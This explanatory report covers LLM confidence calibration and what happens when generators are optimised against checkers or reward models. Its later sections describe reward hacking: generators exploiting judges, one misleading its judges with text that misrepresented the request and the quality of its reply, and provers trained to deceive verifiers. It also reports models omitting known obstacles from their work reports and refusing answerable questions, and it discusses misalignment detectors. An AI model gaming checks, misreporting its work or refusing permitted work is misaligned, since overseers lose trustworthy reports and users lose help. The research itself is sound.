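Researchers can accidentally produce a hard-easy effect when they sort questions by how many a model got right. Similarly, a forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain every day may be perfectly calibrated, but will look underconfident if we count only the rainy days and overconfident if we count only the dry ones. A fair test needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the model's results.

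Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, built such a test, called LifeEval. They give a model an American's sex and the age the person has already reached, and ask it to guess the age at death. The model also states how confident it is that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Official life tables then give the true probability. For a guess *k*, a margin *r*, a sex *s* and a current age *a*, it is

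$$p = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i(a,s)\,q_i(s)$$

Here *S*ᵢ is the chance of surviving from age *a* to age *i*, and *q*ᵢ is the chance that someone who reaches age *i* dies at that age. The difficulty of a question is 1 minus the probability that the best possible guess is correct. Much of this difficulty is apparent from the question, because a margin of 1 year is harder to hit than one of 20.

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on LifeEval and five other sets of questions. Overall, the models' confidence averaged 88% and their accuracy 79%. The researchers had preregistered their analysis plan, which limits the freedom to pick a method that flatters the results. They departed from the plan in a few places, including in LifeEval, where they used true probabilities instead of counting each answer as a hit or a miss.

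On LifeEval's 1-year margin, average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. On the 20-year margin, average confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. The slope in the table measures how much overconfidence grows with difficulty. It is 0 when confidence falls as fast as the true probability and 1 when confidence doesn't fall at all. The last column covers 86 logic puzzles from the US law school admission test.

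| Model | LifeEval: confidence / true probability | Slope | Logic: confidence / accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 80% / 53% | 1.00 | 67% / 29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% / 48% | 0.94 | 89% / 34% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72% / 54% | 0.87 | 90% / 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 64% / 53% | 0.78 | 64% / 35% |
| GPT-4o | 60% / 55% | 0.60 | 86% / 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64% / 54% | 0.19 | 97% / 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50% / 54% | 0.33 | 71% / 45% |
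| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 53% / 54% | 0.18 | 81% / 42% |
| GPT-o3 | 54% / 54% | 0.19 | 82% / 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53% / 54% | 0.09 | 98% / 97% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57% / 54% | 0.05 | 100% / 95% |

Claude Haiku 3's confidence hardly changed with difficulty. The five models marketed as reasoning models, the last five in the table, were much better calibrated, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037 on LifeEval compared with 0.150 for the other six. Some of them may have recited the life tables from memory. A judge model found strong signs of this in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of GPT-o3's. On the 36 GPT-o3 answers without any such sign, the slope was 0.41 instead of 0.19. But Claude Sonnet 3.7 almost never showed strong signs of using the tables, and its slope was only 0.18, so memory can't explain all of the improvement.

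The logic puzzles were hard for GPT-4o, which was overconfident by 50 points, and easy for GPT-o3, which was underconfident by 15. Developers therefore can't assume that questions that are hard for one model are hard for another. GPT-o3 was also underconfident on reading questions from a US college entrance test, with 98% accuracy and 76% confidence. Users who relied on the 76% figure would have rechecked many correct answers.

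Michael and colleagues think the hard-easy effect arises because confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, and so falls less than accuracy does as questions get harder. If so, a single correction that lowers confidence on all questions would improve calibration on hard questions but worsen it on easy ones.

### When asking the model again helps

A developer who doubts a confidence score can ask the model whether its answer is right, but how much this second call helps also depends on the questions. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself*, Phalod (2026) compared it with two scores that need no second call. Each of five small open models, with about 1 to 8 billion parameters, chose the option whose words had the highest average log-probability, then judged that choice with a version of P(True). The other two scores convert the log-probabilities of each option's words into a confidence,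 one using their average and the other their total.

ARC-Challenge consists of difficult school science questions, and TruthfulQA of questions that invite common misconceptions. The table gives AUROCs for four of the models.

| Test and model | Average log-probability | Asking the model | Total log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.555 | 0.886 | 0.753 |
| ARC-Challenge, Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.759 | 0.693 |
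| ARC-Challenge, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.511 | 0.463 | 0.533 |
| TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.593 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| TruthfulQA, Phi-2 | 0.590 | 0.608 | 0.659 |
| TruthfulQA, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.614 | 0.494 | 0.578 |
| TruthfulQA, TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.562 | 0.363 | 0.503 |

On ARC-Challenge, asking Qwen2.5-7B let it answer 46% of the questions with a 10% error rate, compared with 33% using the total log-probability and 1% using the average. On TruthfulQA, asking let it answer 0.3% of the questions at the same error rate, compared with 12% using the total and 0.4% using the average. TinyLlama's AUROC of 0.363 means it gave its wrong answers higher confidence than its right ones more often than not. Describing the task as an audit in the prompt raised a smaller Qwen model's AUROC on TruthfulQA to 0.62, from 0.55 with the standard prompt.

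Phalod suggests that a model may detect a slip in fragile reasoning but not a fluent falsehood that it treats as true. This fits the evidence on shared blind spots, though Phalod cautions that the two tests differ in many other ways. Some of the gain on ARC-Challenge may instead come from a crude method of choosing answers, which leaves obvious errors for a second check to catch. DeepSeek's accuracy there was only 28%, when guessing among four options would give 25%. Total log-probability is also used to choose the answers it scores, so they aren't exactly the same set of right and wrong answers that the other two measures score.

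### Three languages in one judgement

Using a system in another language is a common way to give it new questions. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, point out that the question, the answer, and the instruction asking whether the answer is right can each be in a different language. They varied all three independently among English, French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Hindi.

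Ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters answered 960 questions from each of three collections, in all 36 combinations of question language and requested answer language, producing 1,036,800 answers. Each model then judged each of its answers six times, with the instructions in a different language each time.

On exam questions, the language of the question affected accuracy most. Accuracy was 19.8 points higher in English than in Hindi, while the requested answer language changed it by at most 2.6 points. The 19.8-point gap is probably an overestimate, because the researchers found serious translation defects in up to 10 of the 24 items they checked in Chinese and Hindi. On questions about particular cultures, the requested answer language mattered more than the question language.

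Matching the answer's language to that of the question or the instruction raised AUROC by 0.02 to 0.03 on trivia and cultural questions, but didn't improve calibration. Changing only the instruction's language shifted ECE by up to 0.04, even though the answers and their accuracy stayed the same. French instructions gave the lowest ECE in all three collections, and Korean or Chinese instructions gave the highest. In an extreme case, a model gave a correct French answer a confidence of 1.00 when the instruction was in English or French, and less than 0.001 when it was in Chinese or Hindi.

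These shifts are small compared with the average ECE, which was between 0.27 and 0.37 in every collection. A team that picked the best instruction language would still have badly calibrated scores. The study tested only small models and one way of reading confidence, so larger models may do better.

Yeom and colleagues also found that their automated grader was unreliable on the exam questions. In a sample, it marked 66% of answers correct, while human reviewers accepted 38%. Its marks would have shrunk the gap between English and Hindi from 19.8 points to 3.8. The researchers therefore replaced it with a program that compares the chosen option with the answer key. Refitting confidence to the grader's marks would have made the Hindi scores look far more reliable than they were.

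### Wrong answers and abstentions in late 2026

The models in these experiments are small or old. Public tests offer evidence about when the strongest current models abstain. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, has 3,000 factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. A model's score is the percentage of questions it answers correctly minus the percentage it answers incorrectly, so abstentions count as zero. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the first version in November 2025, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones.

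Scores have since risen sharply, even though the October 2026 revision removed questions that had become too easy. Before the release of Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with a net score of 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Its net score of 46 implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and left about 10% unanswered or partly answered. Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 11%, meaning that it gave wrong answers to 11% of the questions it didn't get right. Combined with its net score, this implies that it answered about 59% of all the questions correctly and 5% wrongly. Carbon therefore gave fewer right answers than Fable, but less than a quarter as many wrong ones.

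Which model is better depends on how many points a wrong answer loses. If it loses 3 points instead of 1, Fable 5.1 scores about 2 and Carbon about 45. If it loses none, Fable 5.1 scores 68 and Carbon 59. The two tie when a wrong answer loses about half a point. These figures assume that the models would answer the same way if the question stated the penalty, which Kalai and colleagues propose it should.

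A hallucination rate can mislead by itself because its denominator, the questions the model didn't answer correctly, shrinks as accuracy rises. A model that gets 90% right, gets 5% wrong and abstains on 5% has a rate of 50%. One that gets 50% right, gets 10% wrong and abstains on 40% has a rate of 20%, although it makes twice as many errors. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, but its net score was outside the top three, so it can't have answered more than about 48% of the questions correctly.

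In mid-November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second to Fable 5.2 in accuracy on this test and on HLE-Diamond, a 1,000-question revision of the expert-level test Humanity's Last Exam. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, its overall index counts accuracy and hallucination on AA-Omniscience separately but only accuracy on HLE-Diamond, so a high rank on HLE-Diamond is not evidence of good calibration.

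Developers' own figures also need careful reading. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra in September and found that OpenAI had lowered the model's reported hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2% within hours, and had lowered the figure for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimates. A deployer can't assume that such a rate applies to other questions, or compare it with an AA-Omniscience rate, which uses a different measure.

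### One number for a long task

An agent may search files, make calculations and write a report before anyone sees a result. A single confidence estimate for the report has to cover every step. If a legal memo contains 30 factual claims, each with an independent 98% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 55%. On Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, a memo with one material factual error, such as an invented citation, gets no credit on the main measure.

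Independence is only a rough assumption, because an agent can correct an early mistake or build on it. Repeated runs give some evidence of which happens. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports OpenAI's finding that for 62.5% of the questions in AA-AnalystAgent, a test with real spreadsheets, Astra answered correctly in all five attempts.

Two very different patterns of error could produce Astra's 62.5% rate of answering a question correctly in all five runs. If every question has the same chance of success, that chance is about 91%, since 0.91⁵ is about 0.625. Errors are then scattered across runs, and comparing a few runs would reveal most of them. At the other extreme, Astra always succeeds on 62.5% of the questions and always fails on the rest. If it fails with the same wrong answer each time, the runs agree perfectly and comparing them reveals no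 errors. The average accuracy of a single attempt could be anywhere between 62.5% and 91%, and a deployer needs the results of individual runs to calculate it.

A person or model that judges only the agent's closing report may also lack the relevant facts. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when describing their work. If an agent can't open one of five spreadsheets, estimates its contents and leaves this out of its report, a scorer that reads only the report will be too confident, even if engineers calibrated it well on complete reports.

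Calibrating confidence for whole tasks takes many tasks, because each one yields a single outcome. Even if a deployer graded all 120 tasks in Harvey LAB-AA, the measured success rate would be uncertain by up to 9 percentage points either way, and by more within each group if the tasks were divided by confidence. Grading intermediate results gives more data, but the deployer still has to learn how often a task fails when every checked step looks right.

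### Refitting the score and setting a threshold

The first remedy is to grade a random sample of answers to the new questions. Grading about 100 answers measures overall accuracy to within 10 percentage points, which may be enough for a rough correction. In the opening example, accuracy fell from 80% to 40%, so the odds of a right answer fell from 4:1 to 2:3, a factor of six. Dividing the odds behind each confidence value by six turns 91% into 64% and 53% into 16%, which are the true rates on the harder questions.

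This shortcut works only if the verifier still gives high scores to the same share of right answers and the same share of wrong ones. These shares often change. For example, Zhou, Xu and colleagues found that judges accept a smaller share of right answers on hard problems. Engineers should therefore check the accuracy of high-scoring and low-scoring answers separately, for each language and type of task.

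The correction also changes which questions the system should answer. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the threshold for answering is 75%, and the system should answer none of the 100 harder questions. With the old values, it would have answered the high-scoring half and scored 32 − 54 = −22.

A deployer can often pass a question to a person instead of leaving it unanswered. If that person always answers correctly but takes time worth *c* points, and a wrong answer from the model loses *L* points, the model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds

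$$1 - \frac{c}{1+L}$$

With *L* = 3 and *c* = 0.4, the threshold is 90%, compared with 75% when the alternative is no answer. If the person's time is worth 2 points, the threshold falls to 50%. The deployer should also keep grading a random sample of the answers the system gives without human help, because users may not notice when one is wrong.

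## What happens when a generator is optimised against its checker

Engineers usually measure a checker's error rates on ordinary answers. Those rates can mislead once a system selects answers because they pass. Such selection happens when the system draws many answers and returns the first one the checker accepts, and when developers train the generator to score higher with the checker. Users may also search for inputs that get past a checker, as with jailbreaks.

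### Sampling until an answer passes

Suppose a generator solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, and a checker accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, 100 are right and the checker accepts 90 of them. It also accepts 495 of the 9,900 wrong ones. Only 90 of the 585 accepted answers, or about 15%, are right.

More sampling doesn't fix this. A single attempt has a 6% chance of passing, so at least one of 100 will almost certainly pass, but the first answer to pass still has only a 15% chance of being right. To raise that chance to 90%, the checker would have to accept no more than 0.1% of wrong answers. Adding a second checker with the same error rates would raise it from 15% to 77% if the two made independent errors, but language models seldom do. *FUSE* (2026), a method for combining verifiers, warns that plain averages and majority votes can do poorly because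 they give unreliable verifiers as much weight as good ones.

On a mixed set of problems, extra attempts make the accepted answers less reliable. Suppose the same checker is used on 100 problems, and the generator's attempts are correct 90% of the time on half of them and 1% of the time on the other half.

| Attempts allowed per problem | Right answers returned | Wrong answers returned |
|---|---|---|
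| 1 | 41 | 3 |
| 2 | 49 | 5 |
| 10 | 53 | 19 |
| No limit | 57 | 43 |

Answers to easy problems pass the checker early, so later attempts go almost entirely to hard problems, where most accepted answers are wrong. If a wrong answer loses one point, the score is highest with two attempts, even if computing costs nothing.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in programming tasks. They used the tests from two standard collections, HumanEval and MBPP, as the checker, and much longer test suites to decide which programs were correct. In one task, a program had to return only the positive numbers in a list. One wrong solution turned decimals into whole numbers but passed the short tests because they contained only whole numbers.

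Among programs that passed the short tests, those from weaker models failed the long tests more often. For several models, even unlimited attempts couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models in that experiment. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) has since confirmed the link between a model's accuracy and its false positives, and extended it to a third collection of problems.

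This is compatible with the finding by Zhou, Xu and colleagues that strong generators make errors that are harder to catch. Stroebl and colleagues measured how many accepted programs were wrong, which depends on how many wrong programs the model writes. A weak model can have more wrong programs among its accepted ones even if the checker catches a larger share of its errors.

The size of the effect is less certain. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites an inspection of programs that passed MBPP's original tests but failed the extended ones, which found that only about half of the programs were actually wrong.

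### A rising score and falling quality

Training a generator against a checker can teach it to produce whatever the checker accepts, whereas sampling leaves the generator unchanged. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer they would prefer. Over-optimisation begins when further training raises the score the reward model gives while the quality that score was supposed to measure falls.

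Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's choices. They then optimised GPT-3 models against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

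They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which grows as a model's output probabilities move away from those it started with. With *d* for the square root of that divergence, the gold score followed

$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

for reinforcement learning, and

$$R_{\mathrm{best\text{-}of\text{-}}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

when a system draws *n* answers and returns the one with the highest proxy score. The constants α and β depend on the proxy and on the method. In the second formula, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/2β and is back at its starting value at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at *d* = 2, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 answers. Choosing from 22,000 would lose a quarter of the gain. Gao and colleagues fitted this formula to results with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly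 predicted the results with up to 60,000.

Part of the shortfall comes from noise. If a proxy's score is the true quality plus random error, and both vary equally, choosing an answer that scores two points higher gains only one point of quality on average. Quality still rises, though, and it generally falls only when the optimised answers leave the range in which the proxy's scores track quality. For instance, a proxy trained on data in which longer answers were always better may keep scoring longer answers higher after the extra text has stopped helping.

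Larger proxies and more training comparisons delayed the decline. Penalising the generator for moving away from its starting point worked no better than stopping early. The decline also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a model directly on people's preferences.

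### Which errors a generator learns to exploit

Later research suggests that the checker's error rate matters less than whether the generator can reproduce the errors. If errors are random, a right answer still gets a higher reward on average than a wrong one. The average difference is *r* − *w*, where *r* and *w* are the shares of right and wrong answers the checker accepts. In the sampling example this difference is 0.85, so random errors at those rates should slow training only a little.

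Gupta and Joshi describe a test in which researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of maths questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72% accuracy, compared with 76% when all the rewards were right, but a Llama model's accuracy collapsed when 30% were reversed. In another experiment, the checker accepted any answer containing a particular word. The generator learned to use the word, and its accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 86%.

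A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers doesn't show whether it has such a weakness. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small Qwen model on maths with seven judges. The six judges they measured were 93% to 99% accurate on the model's ordinary answers, with right and wrong answers weighted equally, yet the model learned to exploit several of them. One judge was more accurate than the model it was built from (98% against 93%), but the Qwen model exploited it in all three runs on hard problems and the original in only one.

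Lyu and colleagues could predict which kind of empty answer the generator would exploit first by multiplying how often the generator already produced each kind by how often the judge accepted it. In a step with 256 answers, a kind that appears 2% of the time and passes 60% of the time earns about 3.1 rewards. One that appears 1% of the time and passes 90% of the time earns 2.3, so the generator should learn the first kind sooner, even though the judge is better at catching it. The kind with the highest product came first in all 12 main runs with exploitation, while the kind the judge accepted most often came first in only six.

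Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. The training method compares each answer with seven others to the same question, and reinforces an accepted answer more strongly when the others fail. If only one answer is accepted, its reward is 2.5 standard deviations above the average for the eight, compared with 0.5 if six are accepted.

The experiment probably overstates how soon this would happen by itself. Only 19 of the original model's 174,760 answers matched the patterns, so Lyu and colleagues added examples to its training data. Without those examples, the model did not exploit any judge within 300 steps. Longer training, or a model that already produces such answers more often, could give a different result.

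Checking programs can have the same weakness when they test only part of what developers want. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), models had to find a general rule that explained labelled examples. The checker tested only the labels, and trained models learned to satisfy it without finding a rule.

### Judges for medicine and writing

Many tasks have no answer key, so developers give a judge a list of criteria for each question. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on medical and science questions. Some runs used rewards from a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others used rewards from a stronger one, gpt-oss-120b. Three frontier models from different developers, none of them used in training, graded the results.

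Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly accepted as met. With the weak judge, the share of these that all three outside models rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. On a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

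Models that graded answers without the criteria still preferred the original model to the one trained with the strong judge. The criteria mostly rewarded answers for what they included, and training made answers more complete but less accurate and less concise. Using a better judge can't make up for criteria that omit important qualities.

Judges that reason before giving a score present a different problem. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used gpt-oss-120b as a gold judge and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate it. Generators trained with judges that didn't reason first followed the familiar pattern, in which their own judge's scores became nearly perfect while the gold judge's scores fell. With reasoning judges, the gold judge's scores rose too.

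When the researchers read more than 100 outputs from one of these generators, they found that it had learned to mislead the judges. It avoided the task and added text that misrepresented both the request and the quality of the reply. This also worked on GPT-4.1, which wasn't used in training. On a public creative writing test judged by GPT-4.1, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to warn against the pattern didn't stop it.

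### Separate weights, shared errors

A checker stops being independent of the generator when its score serves as the training reward, even if the two have separate weights. Suppose a generator is right 60% of the time, and a checker accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. An accepted answer then has a 96% chance of being right. If training leaves the generator's accuracy unchanged but makes its wrong answers pass 60% of the time, that chance falls to 69%. Any confidence score that engineers fitted to the checker's earlier verdicts is now too high, even though the checker's network has not changed.

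The generator can also pick up the checker's mistaken doubts. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) describes models that refused questions they could answer correctly because the judge used in training had doubted answers of that kind. Training with a jury of several judges still passed on the doubts that the judges shared.

Rewarding a model for agreeing with its own other answers avoids the doubts about using a separate judge, and in that paper it worked as well as an answer key. But over longer training this reward can become unreliable, as an outside judge can, because the model is being optimised against it. In one run that Gupta and Joshi describe, the accuracy of such rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the average reward kept rising.

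### Retraining the checker on new outputs

Developers can collect the generator's latest outputs, have people mark them, and retrain the checker before continuing. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same amount of optimisation into *k* rounds should raise the final gold score by

$$\beta\, d \ln k$$

if α and β stay constant. Going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four, so the benefit of each extra round shrinks. Retraining also leaves the loss from random noise untouched.

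*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of RLHF on small models, with a larger "gold" model in place of human judges. After a single round, heavy optimisation pushed the gold score below its starting level. With retraining, the score stayed above that level, but the gains faded after about three rounds and some over-optimisation remained. The best results came from keeping the comparisons from every round and restarting the generator from its original version each time. Generators that continued from an over-optimised version often failed to recover.

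Retraining a judge can also target known exploits. In a study that Gupta and Joshi review, retraining cut a judge's average number of false positives during training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses. A fresh search still found text that the retrained judges accepted in 9% to 31% of cases. *Gaia2* (2026), which presents a test for agents, describes stopping one exploit by adding a check on the style of the agent's output. Such repairs are worth making, but each covers only exploits that have already been found.

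### Training a generator to deceive the checker

Another approach is to search for the checker's errors on purpose. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this with school maths problems whose answers they knew:

1. They train a small verifier to tell right solutions from wrong ones.
2. They train a larger model, the prover, in two roles. In the helpful role it earns rewards for right solutions that convince the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for wrong ones that do.
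3. They add the new solutions to the verifier's training data and start another round, with both models reset to their original weights.

Over the rounds, sneaky provers generally needed more training to fool the verifier, but this depended heavily on the verifier's size. After the first round, a verifier trained with a hundredth of the prover's compute resisted every attack the researchers tried, while attacks on one trained with a thousandth kept succeeding for several rounds. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust. The researchers suspect a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model very similar to itself, though poor training settings may also explain the lack of improvement.

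The game also made solutions easier for people to check. When Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover only for right answers, its solutions became so strange that people given 45 seconds per solution judged them less accurately. The helpful prover kept its solutions readable but solved fewer problems than the one trained only for right answers, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to reduce it by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the rough working as a solution that a verifier can follow.

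The game needs an answer key to decide how to reward each solution, just as DeepSeek's meta-verifier needed human marks. These methods get more use out of a trusted source of marks, but they still depend on having one.

### Keeping one checker out of training

Developers can also reserve a checker for testing the finished model. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* illustrates the advantage with misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers didn't intend. Suppose 90% of the available training methods produce a misaligned model, and a test correctly classifies 90% of aligned models and 90% of misaligned ones. Among 100 models, 9 of the 10 aligned ones pass, and so do 9 of the 90 misaligned ones. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned, up from 10% before the test. If developers instead train every model until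 it passes, passing no longer separates the two groups, and the chance may stay at 10%.

Discarding models that fail and trying again is a form of sampling, so more tries don't raise the 50%. It is also a poor defence when good models are rare. The same post concedes that if 1% of models are aligned and they pass twice as often as the others, only about 2% of the models that pass will be aligned. Developers who change their methods after every failure also gradually fit those methods to the test, even if the test score is never part of the training reward.

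Developers who keep a checker in reserve give up whatever the generator could have learned from it. The reply *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy* argues that some checks are more useful in training and others in reserve. The reserved check should also use different evidence from the check used in training. The panel in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment detected the weak judge's errors, whereas the trick that worked on the judges in Liu and colleagues' experiment also worked on GPT-4.1. Stroebl and colleagues could count false positives only because their long tests contained inputs missing from the short ones.

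### Having people read a sample

People can spot an absurd answer even when several models approve it, as Liu and colleagues did. How many outputs they need to read depends on how common the exploit is. If it appears in 5% of accepted outputs, a random sample of 100 will contain at least one example 99% of the time. At 0.1%, a sample of that size will contain no examples 90% of the time. Sampling repeatedly during training helps because a successful exploit tends to become more common.

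Readers must also recognise the error. In a pilot by Kirchner and colleagues, people under time pressure became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as the rounds went on, though the researchers warn that the pilot had design flaws. An audit for subtle errors therefore needs readers with enough time and expertise to check each answer in full, which limits how many answers they can check.
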